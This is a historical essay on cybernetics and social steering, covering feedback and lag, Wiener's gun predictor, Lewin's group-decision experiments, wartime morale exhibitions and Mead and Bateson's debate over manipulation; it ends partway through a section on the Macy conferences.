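# Steering by feedback and forums: cybernetics and the control of machines

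## Steering, command and the feedback loop

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It took shape during the 1940s, mostly in the United States and Britain, among mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists who thought that a gun turret, a nervous system and a government all act, register the results and adjust what they do next. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field after the Greek *kybernetes*, steersman. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, traces the same root through the Latin *gubernator* to the English "governor", which means both a ruler and the device that keeps a steam engine at an even speed. Some of the founders came to think that power over a complex system lies less in giving it orders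 than in arranging what information it receives about itself and who meets whom.

The view rests on a distinction between command and steering. Command is control by instructions fixed in advance and passed down, with no correction from results. Steering is control by repeated correction, or by arranging the conditions in which others correct themselves. The historian Otto Mayr, on whose work Mindell builds, used the mechanical clock as the symbol of command. The clock's maker settles every movement beforehand, and nothing that happens at the hands changes the design. Mindell's example is a rowing boat with a phonograph in place of the coxswain, playing orders on a preset schedule.

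James Watt's governor of 1788 controls a steam engine by feedback. The engine spins two balls on a shaft. When it runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When it runs too slowly, they drop and the valve opens. This keeps the speed steady when the load or steam pressure changes, even if nobody foresaw the change. Organisations mix command and feedback. Mindell's example of rigid command is the German army of 1914, which nobody could stop or redirect once it was moving. But he also observes that military systems work best when their units can act on their own.

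Watt's spinning balls supply feedback, which is information about a system's results that returns to the system and changes what it does next. Negative feedback reduces the gap between the actual state and the goal, while positive feedback widens it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Gain is how strongly a controller corrects for a given error, and lag is the delay between an event and the correction for it. On the social side of the subject, a forum is an arranged gathering, in person or by correspondence, whose membership and rules shape what the participants conclude. Examples include committees, panels of experts who answer questionnaires by post, and the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where much of cybernetics took shape.

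### Gain and lag in numbers

A short calculation shows why feedback looked so attractive and also where it goes wrong. Let e(t) be the error at step t, say a ship's distance from its course. At each step the helmsman removes a fraction g of the error (the gain) and the wind adds a push d:

e(t+1) = (1 − g)·e(t) + d

If a ship starts on course with a gain of 0.5 and a steady push of 1, its error over the first four steps is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it approaches 2. At an error of 2, the correction is half of 2, which cancels the push. In general, the error settles at d/g, the push divided by the gain. A fixed plan with no correction has g = 0, so the ship drifts one unit further at every step and is off by 10 after ten steps.

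The comparison favors feedback in one respect, because the planner does not know the wind beforehand. A planner who did could write an opposite push into the plan and hold the error at zero, which a helmsman with a gain of 0.5 never manages. Correction works better than command when the disturbance is unknown or keeps changing.

A higher gain g makes the resting value d/g smaller, but if the gain is too high, the error never settles. Each step multiplies the error's distance from its resting value by (1 − g), so the error settles when that factor lies between −1 and 1, or equivalently when the gain is between 0 and 2. Above 1, the helmsman overcorrects and the ship swings to either side of its resting value. These swings shrink if the gain is below 2 and grow if it is above 2.

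Now suppose that the helmsman works from news that is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1) + d

The resting value is still d/g. Whether the ship ever gets there is another matter. Deviations from it now grow or shrink like powers of z, where z solves z² − z + g = 0. The two solutions multiply to g, so they cannot both be smaller than 1 in size once g reaches 1, and for every gain between 0 and 1 they both are. A single step of lag has therefore cut the range of stable gain in half, from 0–2 to 0–1. With the same steady push of 1:

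| Gain | Correction on time | Correction one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | settles at 5 | settles at 5 |
| 0.5 | settles at 2 | rises to 2.5, then settles at 2 |
| 1 | settles at 1 | cycles between 0 and 2 without end |
| 1.2 | settles at about 0.83 | swings that keep growing |

In the bottom right-hand case, the error peaks at 2, then at about 3, then at about 4.4, swinging to the other side in between. These swings compound, whereas a ship without a helmsman drifts at a constant rate, so a helmsman who corrects strongly using delayed information eventually does worse than no helmsman. With the same delay but milder corrections, the error settles at 5. If the delay cannot be shortened, it is better to make smaller corrections.

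### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener met this problem while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. He had offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in a letter of 20 September 1940, when Britain was under air attack (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the bomber would be by then. Existing devices assumed that it would fly straight and extended its line of flight. In his final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) explained why this failed even when pilots meant to fly straight. Bumpy air and irregularities in the aircraft disturb its path. The crews tracking it from the ground also make errors, and small errors in the estimated speed become large misses 20 seconds later.

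Wiener's first design was an electrical circuit that approximated perfect anticipation. He tried it on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer. The circuit could predict straight stretches very well, but it overshot enormously when the course changed from one straight line to another, and the more exact the anticipation, the worse the overshoot. Wiener concluded that he had to trade accuracy against stability, much as the helmsman must when he chooses a gain, and he used statistics to find the best compromise. He measured how strongly a plane's position at one moment correlated with its position some seconds earlier. From these correlations he computed weights for the last ten seconds of positions that minimized the average squared distance between predicted and actual position.

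He admitted that squared distance from the target was a flawed measure. The army wanted hits, and a shell that bursts a hundred yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squared distance treats the second as far worse. He used it because the mathematics of counting hits was unmanageable.

Julian Bigelow, the engineer on the project, built a test rig. Clockwork moved a guide light across a wall, and an operator chased it with a second spot of light. The control set the spot's speed rather than its position, and was made to feel misleading to the hand, so that nobody could do the task accurately. The resulting tracks wobbled somewhat like an aircraft's. A circuit that Wiener and Bigelow had tuned on earlier runs predicted the tracks well enough for the two men to take the results to the committee funding the work.

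In this scheme the pilot and the gunner are parts of one loop. Najafi and Galison (2003), in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe how Wiener came to treat both men as servomechanisms, devices that correct themselves by feedback, with lags that the designer has to allow for. The gunner takes time to decide and to move the controls, and the gun takes time to turn. Wiener's flight data combined both men's actions in a single signal. He found a marked dip in its spectrum at a period of about 13.5 seconds and attributed the slower movements to the aircraft and the quicker ones to the trackers' mistakes.

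The trials on real flight paths were disappointing. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, gave Wiener recordings of two courses, 303 and 304. His method was compared with the "memory-point" method, which extends a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its present one. Any prediction within 40 yards counted as a hit. On course 303, from which Wiener had computed his weights, his method scored 43 hits and the memory-point method 41. On course 304, his scored 48 and the other 53. A refined version that he reported in January 1943 used statistics from both courses and scored 72 hits in total, against 77 for the memory-point method. He could easily tune a predictor to do slightly better on either course, but not on both at once.

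Wiener wrote that his methods brought no practical improvement, mainly, he thought, because a plane had a considerable chance of changing its flight within 20 seconds. Better analysis of a plane's past flight cannot remove a lag of that length. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Wiener's contract under Warren Weaver was not renewed because the work did not seem practical enough.

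Other groups built automatic guns that did work, and Mindell gives their record against the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London in 1944. The system joined a radar from MIT, a gun director (the computer that aims the gun) from Bell Laboratories, and a fuze that sensed when the shell was near its target. Between 17 July and 31 August it destroyed 1,286 V-1s, 55 per cent of all those shot down, against 22 per cent in the preceding month. Some of the gain came from moving the guns to the coast, where they could fire freely, and from the engineers who went along to adjust them. The V-1 also suited the system because it had no crew and flew straight. The director's calculations were based on level flight, which enemy bomber crews had quickly learned to avoid.

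### From the gun to the glass of water

In the same month as Wiener's last letter on the predictor, he and Bigelow published a short essay with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They set out to classify behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out of it. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final state to reach. They kept the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the action under way.

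A frog's strike at a fly has a goal, but it is too quick for any signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time, so the essay classes it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet the same essay says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It avoids the contradiction by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time".

The essay describes how feedback can fail. A machine chasing a moving light overshoots it. The light then turns the machine back more strongly, so it overshoots again, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, does something similar. He shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. In both cases, the corrections themselves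 cause the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, but this was a guess based on the likeness between the two cases, and they had measured nothing.

The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the essay "the first great paper on cybernetics", as recorded in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that engineers had relied on feedback since the steam governor, and argues that the founding step was deciding to generalise it as far as possible, across machines, animals and people. Mindell is less generous to Wiener, noting that several groups of engineers had developed feedback methods well before 1940 and that Wiener rarely cited their work. Wiener's 1948 book, *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, extended the subject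 further, from error correction to the messages that carry the error, and brought in computing, psychology and psychiatry.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the 1943 essay's notion of purpose excluded nothing. In his examples, recounted by Najafi and Galison, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite final state, and so has a brick that falls on a passer-by. Wiener and Rosenblueth answered that even a loaded roulette wheel could count as purposeful, but that it is passive, unlike a guided missile. They conceded a good deal, because this leaves "purpose" with very little meaning. The distinction then depends on active self-correction, which is better defined and is the only idea that an account of steering needs.

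The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in his notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996). He grants that control in animals, machines and societies is alike, but only at the very general level of "feedback" and the need for a channel of information. The mechanisms differ, and animals manage some control without feedback. In 2021 he softened this a little, saying he had been too optimistic in assuming that everyone who needed the idea of a working feedback channel had already absorbed it. His main point still stands for any claim about politics, because an equation that holds for a gun is a reason to look for the same pattern in a parliament but not evidence that the pattern is there.

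### Did the enemy pilot mark the whole science?

Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that cybernetics does not simply lose its associations with weapons when someone applies it to biology or society. Wiener had no access to the enemy pilot, so he treated man and plane together as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. Galison traces how Wiener extended this model to the Allied gunner, next to the heart and the body's sense of its own position, then to human intention in general, and finally to nature. The enemy in the model was a calculating opponent, different from the subhuman of wartime propaganda and from the invisible people beneath a bomber. On his reading, cybernetics taught people to understand themselves on the model of that opponent.

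This is persuasive as an account of how Wiener got used to describing people from the outside, but his own report fits the thesis less well. In the letter of January 1943, Wiener set deliberate evasion aside because a pilot dodging at 10,000 feet or more turned too sharply for any prediction to be worth making. He tried instead to model a pilot who wanted to fly straight and could not quite do it, using data from an American training camp. Wiener later distinguished two devils that a scientist may face, a "Manichean" one who cheats and an "Augustinian" one who is mere disorder. The pilot in his equations was the Augustinian kind. The interview also describes a machine that started afresh with each pilot and learned his habits, whereas in the reported tests Wiener computed the weights beforehand from recorded courses.

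Engineers could also see their own side as machinery without an enemy to prompt them. Ivan Getting, who led radar-controlled gunnery work at MIT, wanted operators to function as what Mindell calls "human servomechanisms". He started from a radar set that produced more information than a crew could handle, and he argued for automation by saying that people guess wrongly, succumb to battle fever and react slowly. Galison allows that the beliefs that made up cybernetics did not logically have to go together. In the interview he mentions the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to understand societies rather than to fight an enemy. Galison's thesis is therefore strong for Wiener but weaker for the people who took the idea from him.

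### Power over the loop

Several of those people were interested in power, and the helmsman's formula shows how a feedback loop can provide it. If someone tampers with the compass so that it always reports an error 3 units smaller than the true one, the ship settles 5 units off course instead of 2, even though the wind and the helmsman's gain of 0.5 are unchanged. This happens without anyone giving the helmsman an order or his disobeying one. A person can therefore control where the ship settles by choosing what the instruments measure, which goal counts as zero, and how quickly and strongly the correction follows. An organiser who decides whom to invite to a meeting, who speaks when, and what the participants learn of one another's opinions may have similar control over its conclusions.

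People can therefore exercise power by setting up feedback loops and meetings instead of giving orders. Mead and Bateson held some version of this view, as did Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who described government as a problem of steering, and Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who tried to apply cybernetics to the economy of Chile. They were only part of the field, which also served gunnery and automation. Soviet authorities at first rejected cybernetics, but according to Najafi and Galison it later became almost a state philosophy there.

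The formula is also limited to a fixed course and a helmsman who never doubts the compass. People in a meeting can dispute the goal and notice that someone has arranged the meeting. Whether the claim holds for them therefore depends on what happened when organisers tried it on actual groups.

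## Group discussion and designed choice in wartime America

In 1942, the United States had just entered the war, food prices were rising, and officials hoped that families would start to eat hearts, kidneys and brains. Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who had left Germany when the Nazis came to power, studied how to bring about this change among housewives in Iowa. He worked for the Committee on Food Habits, a group of scientists under the National Research Council in Washington. Margaret Mead was the committee's executive secretary.

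Mead had two reasons for avoiding orders. In the National Research Council's *The Problem of Changing Food Habits* (1943), she warned that enforcing nutritional standards in authoritarian ways might endanger democratic participation in other community activities. She also thought that a fixed ration might feed people worse. Curt Richter's experiments suggested that individual animals can choose a good diet for themselves. Mead thought people might conceivably adjust in a similar way, but not if a kitchen serves everyone the same balanced plate. That plate is like a course set in advance, because it leaves no room for appetite to correct the diet as a helmsman corrects a ship's heading. The committee's findings on emergency feeding also favored individual choice. Cooks could best avoid offending people of different backgrounds by preparing single foods with very little seasoning and putting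 the condiments out separately.

### A lecture against a decision

Lewin's *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* begins with the question of who controls what a family eats. His staff interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town of about 60,000 people. Food reaches the table through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and a "gatekeeper" decides what passes through each one. Someone in the family eats most of what reaches the table, so the gatekeeper largely determines the family's diet. In all five income and ethnic groups studied, the wife controlled every channel except gardening. A campaign could therefore try to persuade the wife rather than the whole family, although she took her husband's and children's tastes into account.

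Lewin's team ran the offal experiment with six groups of 13 to 17 women who were already meeting for Red Cross home nursing courses. Two groups came from each of three income levels. One group in each pair heard a lecture, and the other held a discussion that ended in a decision. Each meeting lasted about half an hour.

The lecturer linked nutrition to the war effort, used charts to explain the vitamins and minerals in the three meats, and described how to deal with their smell and texture. She handed out recipes and told the women how much her own family had enjoyed the dishes. In the other groups, Alex Bavelas, an experienced discussion leader, spoke only briefly about the war and the government's difficulties in changing what people ate. He then asked the women how well a direct appeal would work on housewives like themselves. This drew out their objections, such as the smell of kidneys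 cooking. After that, a nutritionist spoke for seven to ten minutes, giving much the same information and the same recipes. Bavelas had also counted the women who had ever served these meats. At the end, he asked the women to decide whether to try one in the coming week.

Interviewers visited the women at home seven days later.

| What the women had done | Group decision (44 women) | Lecture (41 women) |
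|---|---|---|
| Served at least one of the three meats | 52% | 10% |
| Served a meat they had never served before | 32% | 3% |
| Served one, among those who had never served any of the three | 29% of 14 | none of 11 |

Later accounts usually repeat the figures in the middle row. The 3 per cent represents one woman. The difference appeared at every income level. In the three decision groups, 13, 36 and 50 per cent of the women served a meat that was new to them, compared with 0, 8 and 0 per cent in the lecture groups.

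These numbers are less reliable than they look. The method relied on women in the same room influencing one another, so the 85 women are not independent cases. There were really only three pairs of groups, and if the two methods worked equally well, the decision group would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. Bavelas also led all the discussions, so his skill may account for part of the result. The discussion procedure also included a talk about how to determine whether the women had carried out their decisions, which gave them reason to expect that somebody would ask. Lewin lists no such step for the lectures.

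Lewin attributed the result to the act of deciding. He argued that many courses of action remain open after a lecture, while a person who has decided is committed to one of them, and he called this a "freezing" effect. But his decision groups had also talked, been polled, dealt with their objections one by one, made up their minds in a group and seen their neighbours do the same. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these.

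A second experiment in the same report, on whole wheat bread, adds a little evidence. Lewin's colleague Ben Willerman paired eight cooperative dormitories for male students by how much of the bread they already ate. One dormitory in each pair discussed the matter and voted on its own target for the next week. The other then received a letter asking it to reach the same target. All four voting dormitories chose to eat more whole wheat bread, and two voted to give up white bread altogether. The consumption records were poor because bakers failed to deliver enough of one bread or the other, and one enthusiastic group told the waiters to bring out only a few slices of white. From the data he had, Lewin judged that the voting dormitories did better.

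In three of the four dormitories that voted, 78 per cent of the members who answered a questionnaire had welcomed the proposal, against 48 per cent in the dormitories that received a request. The fourth, which Lewin called Group D, had voted for 100 per cent whole wheat by a small majority after a bitter argument. Only 24 per cent of its members had welcomed the proposal, and 57 per cent had disliked it. After this divisive vote, they were less eager to succeed than the matching group that had only received a letter, rating their eagerness at 1.0 against 2.0 on a scale from −4 to +4.

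### The pyjama factory, and which ingredient mattered

Lewin's students took the method into industry, at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Workers there resented being moved to new tasks, and their output fell when they were moved. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), by Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, compared several ways of introducing small changes, such as stacking pressed pyjamas in a box instead of on a flat piece of cardboard.

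Managers simply told the first group, 18 pressers, about the new job and piece rate, and answered questions. A second group of 13 folders chose representatives to help work out the change. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven examiners, every worker took part. Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), a consultancy's retelling, reports that the first group's output dropped to about two-thirds of the old rate and stayed there for 30 days, and that 17 per cent of its members quit within 40 days. The group with representatives got back to its old rate in about two weeks. The groups with full participation recovered faster still and settled at roughly 14 per cent above their starting rate.

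The groups were tiny and did different jobs (pressing, folding and examining), so comparing them proves little by itself. Coch and French ran a better test about ten weeks later, when they moved the 13 remaining pressers to another job, this time with full participation. The pressers recovered quickly, so it is hard to blame the first result on awkward workers, although the angriest of them had left by then. French and two colleagues repeated the study in a Norwegian footwear factory and reported in 1960 that participation made no difference to output. They suggested that participation works only where workers regard it as a legitimate way to settle the matter, and Norwegian workers were used to having unions speak for them.

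Managers at Harwood had already decided that the job would change, but they let workers help decide how. They showed the participating groups two garments that looked alike, one of which had sold for twice the price of the other a year earlier, and let them conclude that costs had to come down. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, find that participation occurred at Harwood only "to a certain degree".

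Edith Pelz tested the parts of the method separately in an experiment published in 1955. She asked psychology students at the University of Michigan to volunteer for research. Some groups heard a lecture on the subject, some discussed it, and some did neither. Some students were then not asked for a decision, some gave one anonymously, and others gave one more or less publicly. Later she checked which students volunteered when they had the chance.

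Discussion was no better than a lecture at getting people to act. Deciding in public was no more effective than deciding in private, which counts against the common explanation that people keep their word because others have heard it. People were more likely to act if they had been asked for a decision at all, and if they belonged to a group in which nearly everyone had decided to volunteer, or seemed to have.

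Pelz's result on consensus needs some care because she assigned the lectures and the forms of decision but could only measure the agreement that arose. A group full of willing people will both agree more and volunteer more. Group D's result also suggests that agreement matters, though, because its vote showed the members how far they were from agreeing. If agreement matters so much, whoever makes opinion visible holds the power in such a meeting. Without giving an order or telling a lie, a leader can control whether the members see how much they agree, by taking a show of hands when he expects most hands to go up and skipping it when he does not.

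In his 1943 report, Lewin described this in terms of forces, channels and barriers, not feedback. He, Mead and Gregory Bateson later attended the Macy conferences, but the Iowa experiments came first and did not depend on cybernetics.

### Many pictures and a chosen path

A skilled leader can reach perhaps forty people in an evening. Other social scientists wanted to strengthen the morale of a whole country, but many of them distrusted radio and film because they had watched Hitler use both. Some thought that broadcast sounds and images bypassed reason and acted on the unconscious. Others thought the problem was that millions of people were listening to a single voice. If they were right, an American propaganda ministry would produce the same kind of submissive citizen that the country was preparing to fight.

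In 1941 more than fifty social scientists and journalists, including Mead, Bateson and the psychologist Gordon Allport, gathered in New York as members of the new Committee for National Morale. They held that a nation's politics reflected the psychology of its people, and that people acquired this psychology from how others communicated with them. In their view, fascism rested on an authoritarian personality, and the alternative was a "democratic personality" that was independent, rational and able to work with people of other races and religions. To sustain it, they thought the country needed a form of communication in which people met many points of view and combined them for themselves.

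The historian Fred Turner calls the resulting form the "democratic surround," an environment of many images or sounds that people move through at their own pace. Refugee artists from the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, knew how to build one. In 1942 Herbert Bayer designed the exhibition *Road to Victory* at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, with photographs selected by Edward Steichen. Visitors walked among enormous enlargements of landscapes, workers and soldiers, lingering or moving on as they chose. The idea was that each visitor would assemble a personal sense of belonging to the country.

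Bayer and Steichen had nevertheless chosen every picture and what hung beside it. A photograph of an explosion at Pearl Harbor hung next to one of laughing Japanese diplomats. Nearby was a photograph of a weathered farmer, with a caption in which he vows that the enemy will get the war it asked for. Dorothea Lange had photographed him in the 1930s among a group of Texas tenant farmers who had lost their land. Visitors could look at the photographs for as long as they liked, but they had no way of knowing that the farmer's expression had nothing to do with Japan.

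Turner admires the committee's vision of a tolerant, racially integrated America, but he also argues that the surround introduced a managerial kind of control, in which people choose freely among options that experts have selected. The government later used the form abroad. Its exhibitions in Brussels in 1958 and Moscow in 1959 filled the space with consumer goods, so that choosing among products replaced choosing among political ideas. Turner's history is strong on what the designers intended, but it is weaker evidence of whether visitors left with more democratic personalities. Testing that would require a comparison like Lewin's, with people who had not seen the show.

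The fear behind all this was also exaggerated. Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed radio research at Columbia University, followed a panel of 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign of 1940. About 8 per cent switched from one party to the other. For roughly half, months of speeches and articles only confirmed a choice they had already made. Republicans and Democrats mostly listened to their own party's candidate, and many voters who wavered credited people they knew more than the radio. Lazarsfeld also described a series of programmes meant to teach tolerance, with each episode devoted to the contribution of a different national group. Each episode's audience seems to have come mainly from the group it praised.

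Radio could move people. In 1938, Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as if it were news. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people heard it and at least a million were frightened, though most were not.

This research weakens the case for the surround in two ways. The mass audience was less passive than the committee feared, so broadcasting was not bound to produce followers. Visitors to an exhibition resist persuasion in the same ways, and may walk past whatever they dislike. Lazarsfeld's voters listened to friends and neighbours, which suggests that Lewin's small meetings had more promise than Bayer's photographs.

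### Mead's case against the blueprint

At a conference on science and religion in New York in September 1941, Mead asked whether social scientists could deliberately cultivate democratic values at all. The proceedings appeared in 1942, with a comment by Bateson, then her husband. Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, reprinted his comment and, in a note, the summary of hers to which he was replying. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

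1. Democracy rests on the moral autonomy of persons, who make their own choices and answer for them.
2. Planners who work towards a defined end have to shape people until they fit it.
3. Shaping people in this way is manipulation. It negates democracy, even if the end is a more democratic society.
4. Social scientists belong to the society that they are trying to change, so they must count themselves as part of the experiment.
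5. Values that only define a direction leave the end open. Planners who keep to such values can use scientific methods to guide the process without overriding anyone's autonomy.

The fourth step makes the argument more than a preference for vagueness. If scientists trick people into tolerance, trickery becomes part of the culture they have made, and they too will live in it. Mead later asked colleagues to accept this themselves. In Atlanta in the 1950s, she suggested that the founders of a new society for systems research use their own theory to think about how to organise it. *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (Sweeting, 2025) discusses her remark that this proposal was related to earlier correspondence with Bateson.

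Her second step is too broad. A city that plans to vaccinate every child by a certain date has a fixed goal, and it can reach that goal by informing parents and letting them decide. A fixed goal leads to manipulation only if the planner refuses to give it up when people say no. The fifth step has the opposite weakness. A ship ordered to keep heading north may end up in many places, but none in the south. Somebody chose the heading, and passengers who wanted to go south have no more say than under a detailed plan. The power to change the heading would protect them, but Mead's formula does not give them that power.

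### Bateson's reply: learning what kind of situation one is in

Bateson agreed with Mead about the danger. He thought the war was partly about whether a few planners would keep for themselves the techniques for manipulating people. He also saw why her advice would sound paradoxical, since it seemed to tell people to give up purpose to achieve their purpose. Most Americans were used to thinking of an act as a means to a later end, and Mead was asking them to find its value in the act itself. Bateson wanted to know how people acquire such a habit of thought.

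Bateson's answer was deutero-learning, or second-level learning. A person who memorises several lists of nonsense syllables gets better at each list with practice, and also at memorising lists in general, so the tenth takes fewer attempts than the first. Bateson called learning each list proto-learning and the change in its speed deutero-learning. He also claimed that people learning a task learn what kind of situation they are in, and come to expect more like it. According to *Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, a history of the concept, he regarded such "apperceptive habits" as by-products of the learning process.

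He took his kinds of situation from the psychology laboratory:

| Situation | Learned at the first level | Expected from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Food follows a bell, whatever the animal does | To salivate at the bell | Events have signs but cannot be influenced |
| Food follows when the animal presses a lever | To press the lever | One's own acts bring rewards |
| A shock follows unless the animal acts in time | To act in time | Harm is always near, and the right act keeps it off |
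| Each step in a sequence leads to the next | To perform the sequence | The value lies in carrying it out properly |

A child's training lasts for years, compared with weeks for an animal, and Bateson thought that whole cultures favour some training situations over others. He and Mead had done fieldwork in Bali. The Balinese, as he described them, kept themselves busy with graceful and ceremonious acts which they enjoyed for their own sake rather than as steps towards a distant goal. That came close to the habit Mead was recommending, but Bateson believed that a vague, constant fear sustained it, and he did not want Americans to copy that fear. He proposed an equally vague hope instead, like that of a scientist or an artist who feels that the great discovery or the perfect sonnet is always just out of reach.

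The laboratory evidence supports much less than Bateson claims. Experiments can measure faster learning of lists, but the idea that a childhood full of situations like Pavlov's bell experiment produces fatalism is a conjecture. Bateson backed it with his own impressions of a few societies. He also does not explain how a government could arrange for its citizens to hope in this way without manipulating them, which was the problem he had set out to solve.

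The idea is still useful because it shows that an arranged choice has two effects. A woman at one of Lewin's lectures learns about kidneys, and also that in matters of food an expert talks and she listens. In a decision group, she learns that her objections count and that she decides. If she later finds out that the leader steered the whole discussion towards a fixed result, she will learn instead that such discussions are staged, and the next leader will meet a more suspicious group. By this standard, organisers should ask what people would come to expect if they knew how the meeting had been arranged.

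### Does arranging choices escape the charge?

Lewin insisted that his team did not manipulate anyone. He placed methods of influence on a scale from orders backed by severe punishment to free choice, and distinguished open approaches from deceptive ones. By manipulation he meant trickery or high-pressure selling. His discussions did well by that test, since Bavelas told the women openly that the government wanted to change food habits and asked for no promise, and nearly half of them served none of the meats.

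The same experiment fails by Mead's standard, because she objected to working towards defined ends, and this experiment aimed to get the women to serve offal within a week. The leader brought them step by step to accept responsibility for a problem he had introduced. Lewin admitted that it was "by no means simple" to reach a conclusion in 45 minutes without manipulation. Mead and Lewin worked for the same committee, and they could both call the method democratic only because they disagreed about what manipulation is.

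Some of Lewin's other remarks are harder to reconcile with his assurances. In another text from the same year, Lewin (1943) wrote that people would have to manage social life far more consciously if they were not to destroy one another. He added that it is easier to affect ten people deeply once they have been melted into a group than to affect one person treated separately, and that revival meetings had always relied on this. A revival preacher conceals nothing and forces nobody, but if the method still works on people who would have resisted it alone, honesty about the aim is not enough to justify Lewin's assurances.

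Lewin's definition is too permissive, because a designer can do a great deal by honest selection, and Mead's is too strict, because any teacher with a syllabus would fail it. A better test is whether the people concerned can change the organiser's aim as well as their own response to it. A dormitory could vote for 66 or 100 per cent whole wheat bread, but the discussion began from a proposal to eat more of it. The workers at Harwood could redesign the task but could not refuse the change. Visitors to *Road to Victory* could change nothing. The designers might learn from ticket sales and reviews how well the show was working, but this gave visitors no say in its purpose.

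Mead's separate condiments are the most defensible example, because the committee did not want to change anyone's taste for salt or pepper and diners ate what they preferred. Arranging choices is easiest to defend when the organiser does not mind which option people choose, but that is also when it is least useful to anyone with a policy to carry out. Later critics of government by feedback would press this point.

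The technique is not tied to democratic purposes either. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Kurt Lewin* notes that Lewin's research attracted advertisers, as well as companies that had customers sell to one another, as at Tupperware parties. Guests at these parties can all see who is buying, so the hostess works under much the same conditions as Bavelas did, but without the wartime justification.

### Bateson in the secret service

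Bateson soon had to use such techniques where openness was impossible. Later in the war he served in South and South-East Asia with the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence and sabotage agency. The anthropologist David Price, who obtained records of this work decades later, found that Bateson had helped to run "black" propaganda, which disguises its source. Radio broadcasts disguised as Japanese exaggerated the official Japanese line so that listeners would stop believing it.

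The plan fitted a theory that Bateson had developed in New Guinea before the war. He had described relationships in which each side's behaviour provokes more of the other's, as when two sides answer each other's boasts until they split apart. He named this process schismogenesis, and later recognised it as positive feedback. Someone who understands such a relationship can damage it by encouraging the escalation. By Lewin's definition the plan was clearly manipulation, because the method fails as soon as listeners know who is talking.

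In a 1944 paper on British India, Bateson applied the same thinking to colonial rule. He pointed to the Soviet treatment of peoples in Siberia, where, he wrote, the authorities encouraged native festivals and dances and acted as an admiring audience. He thought that rulers elsewhere would do well to follow this example, since people who are busy reviving their own culture with official approval have less reason to turn it against the government. Under such a policy, subjects would choose their own dances but would have no say in whether they were ruled.

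On 18 August 1945, nine days after the destruction of Nagasaki, Bateson wrote to William Donovan, the head of the OSS, about how the atomic bomb would change conflict. He expected other countries to acquire the bomb before long, and he thought it would be no use against guerrillas, subversion, propaganda, or economic and diplomatic pressure. He concluded that states would turn to these indirect methods and that the army and navy could no longer defend the country alone. He recommended another agency to combine secret operations, economic controls and psychological pressure.

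His argument needs another premise. The bomb's inability to stop subversion would make subversion more attractive only if the bomb also made open war too dangerous. That requires both sides to have the bomb and each to believe the other would use it. In August 1945 only the United States had it. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, and much of the Cold War then took the form he had described. The United States had already created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, but the memorandum may have added little, because Donovan had been pressing for a permanent intelligence service since before Hiroshima.

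## Meetings run by rules: Macy, Delphi and Syntegration

Much of Lewin's success with the housewives of Iowa may have depended on Alex Bavelas, who led every discussion. After the war, several organisers tried to turn that skill into rules, so that a meeting would work whoever ran it. Frank Fremont-Smith, a physician at a New York foundation, wanted experts to interrupt one another, while researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, kept experts from meeting at all. Decades later, Stafford Beer removed the role of chair.

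### The Macy conferences

Fremont-Smith was medical director of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which paid for medical research. He worried that specialists had stopped learning from one another, and thought the usual conference, where speakers read out finished papers, did little to help. At his own conferences, a small group talked about work in progress. Anyone could interrupt, and late in life he published a neurological justification for interrupting people. Free discussion took priority over authoritative statements.

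The Macy Foundation ran about 160 conferences between 1941 and 1960, on subjects including blood clotting and liver injury. Ten of them, between March 1946 and April 1953, dealt with cybernetics. They followed a meeting on hypnosis and conditioned reflexes in May 1942, where Mead and Bateson heard Rosenblueth present the ideas about purpose that he, Wiener and Bigelow published the next year.

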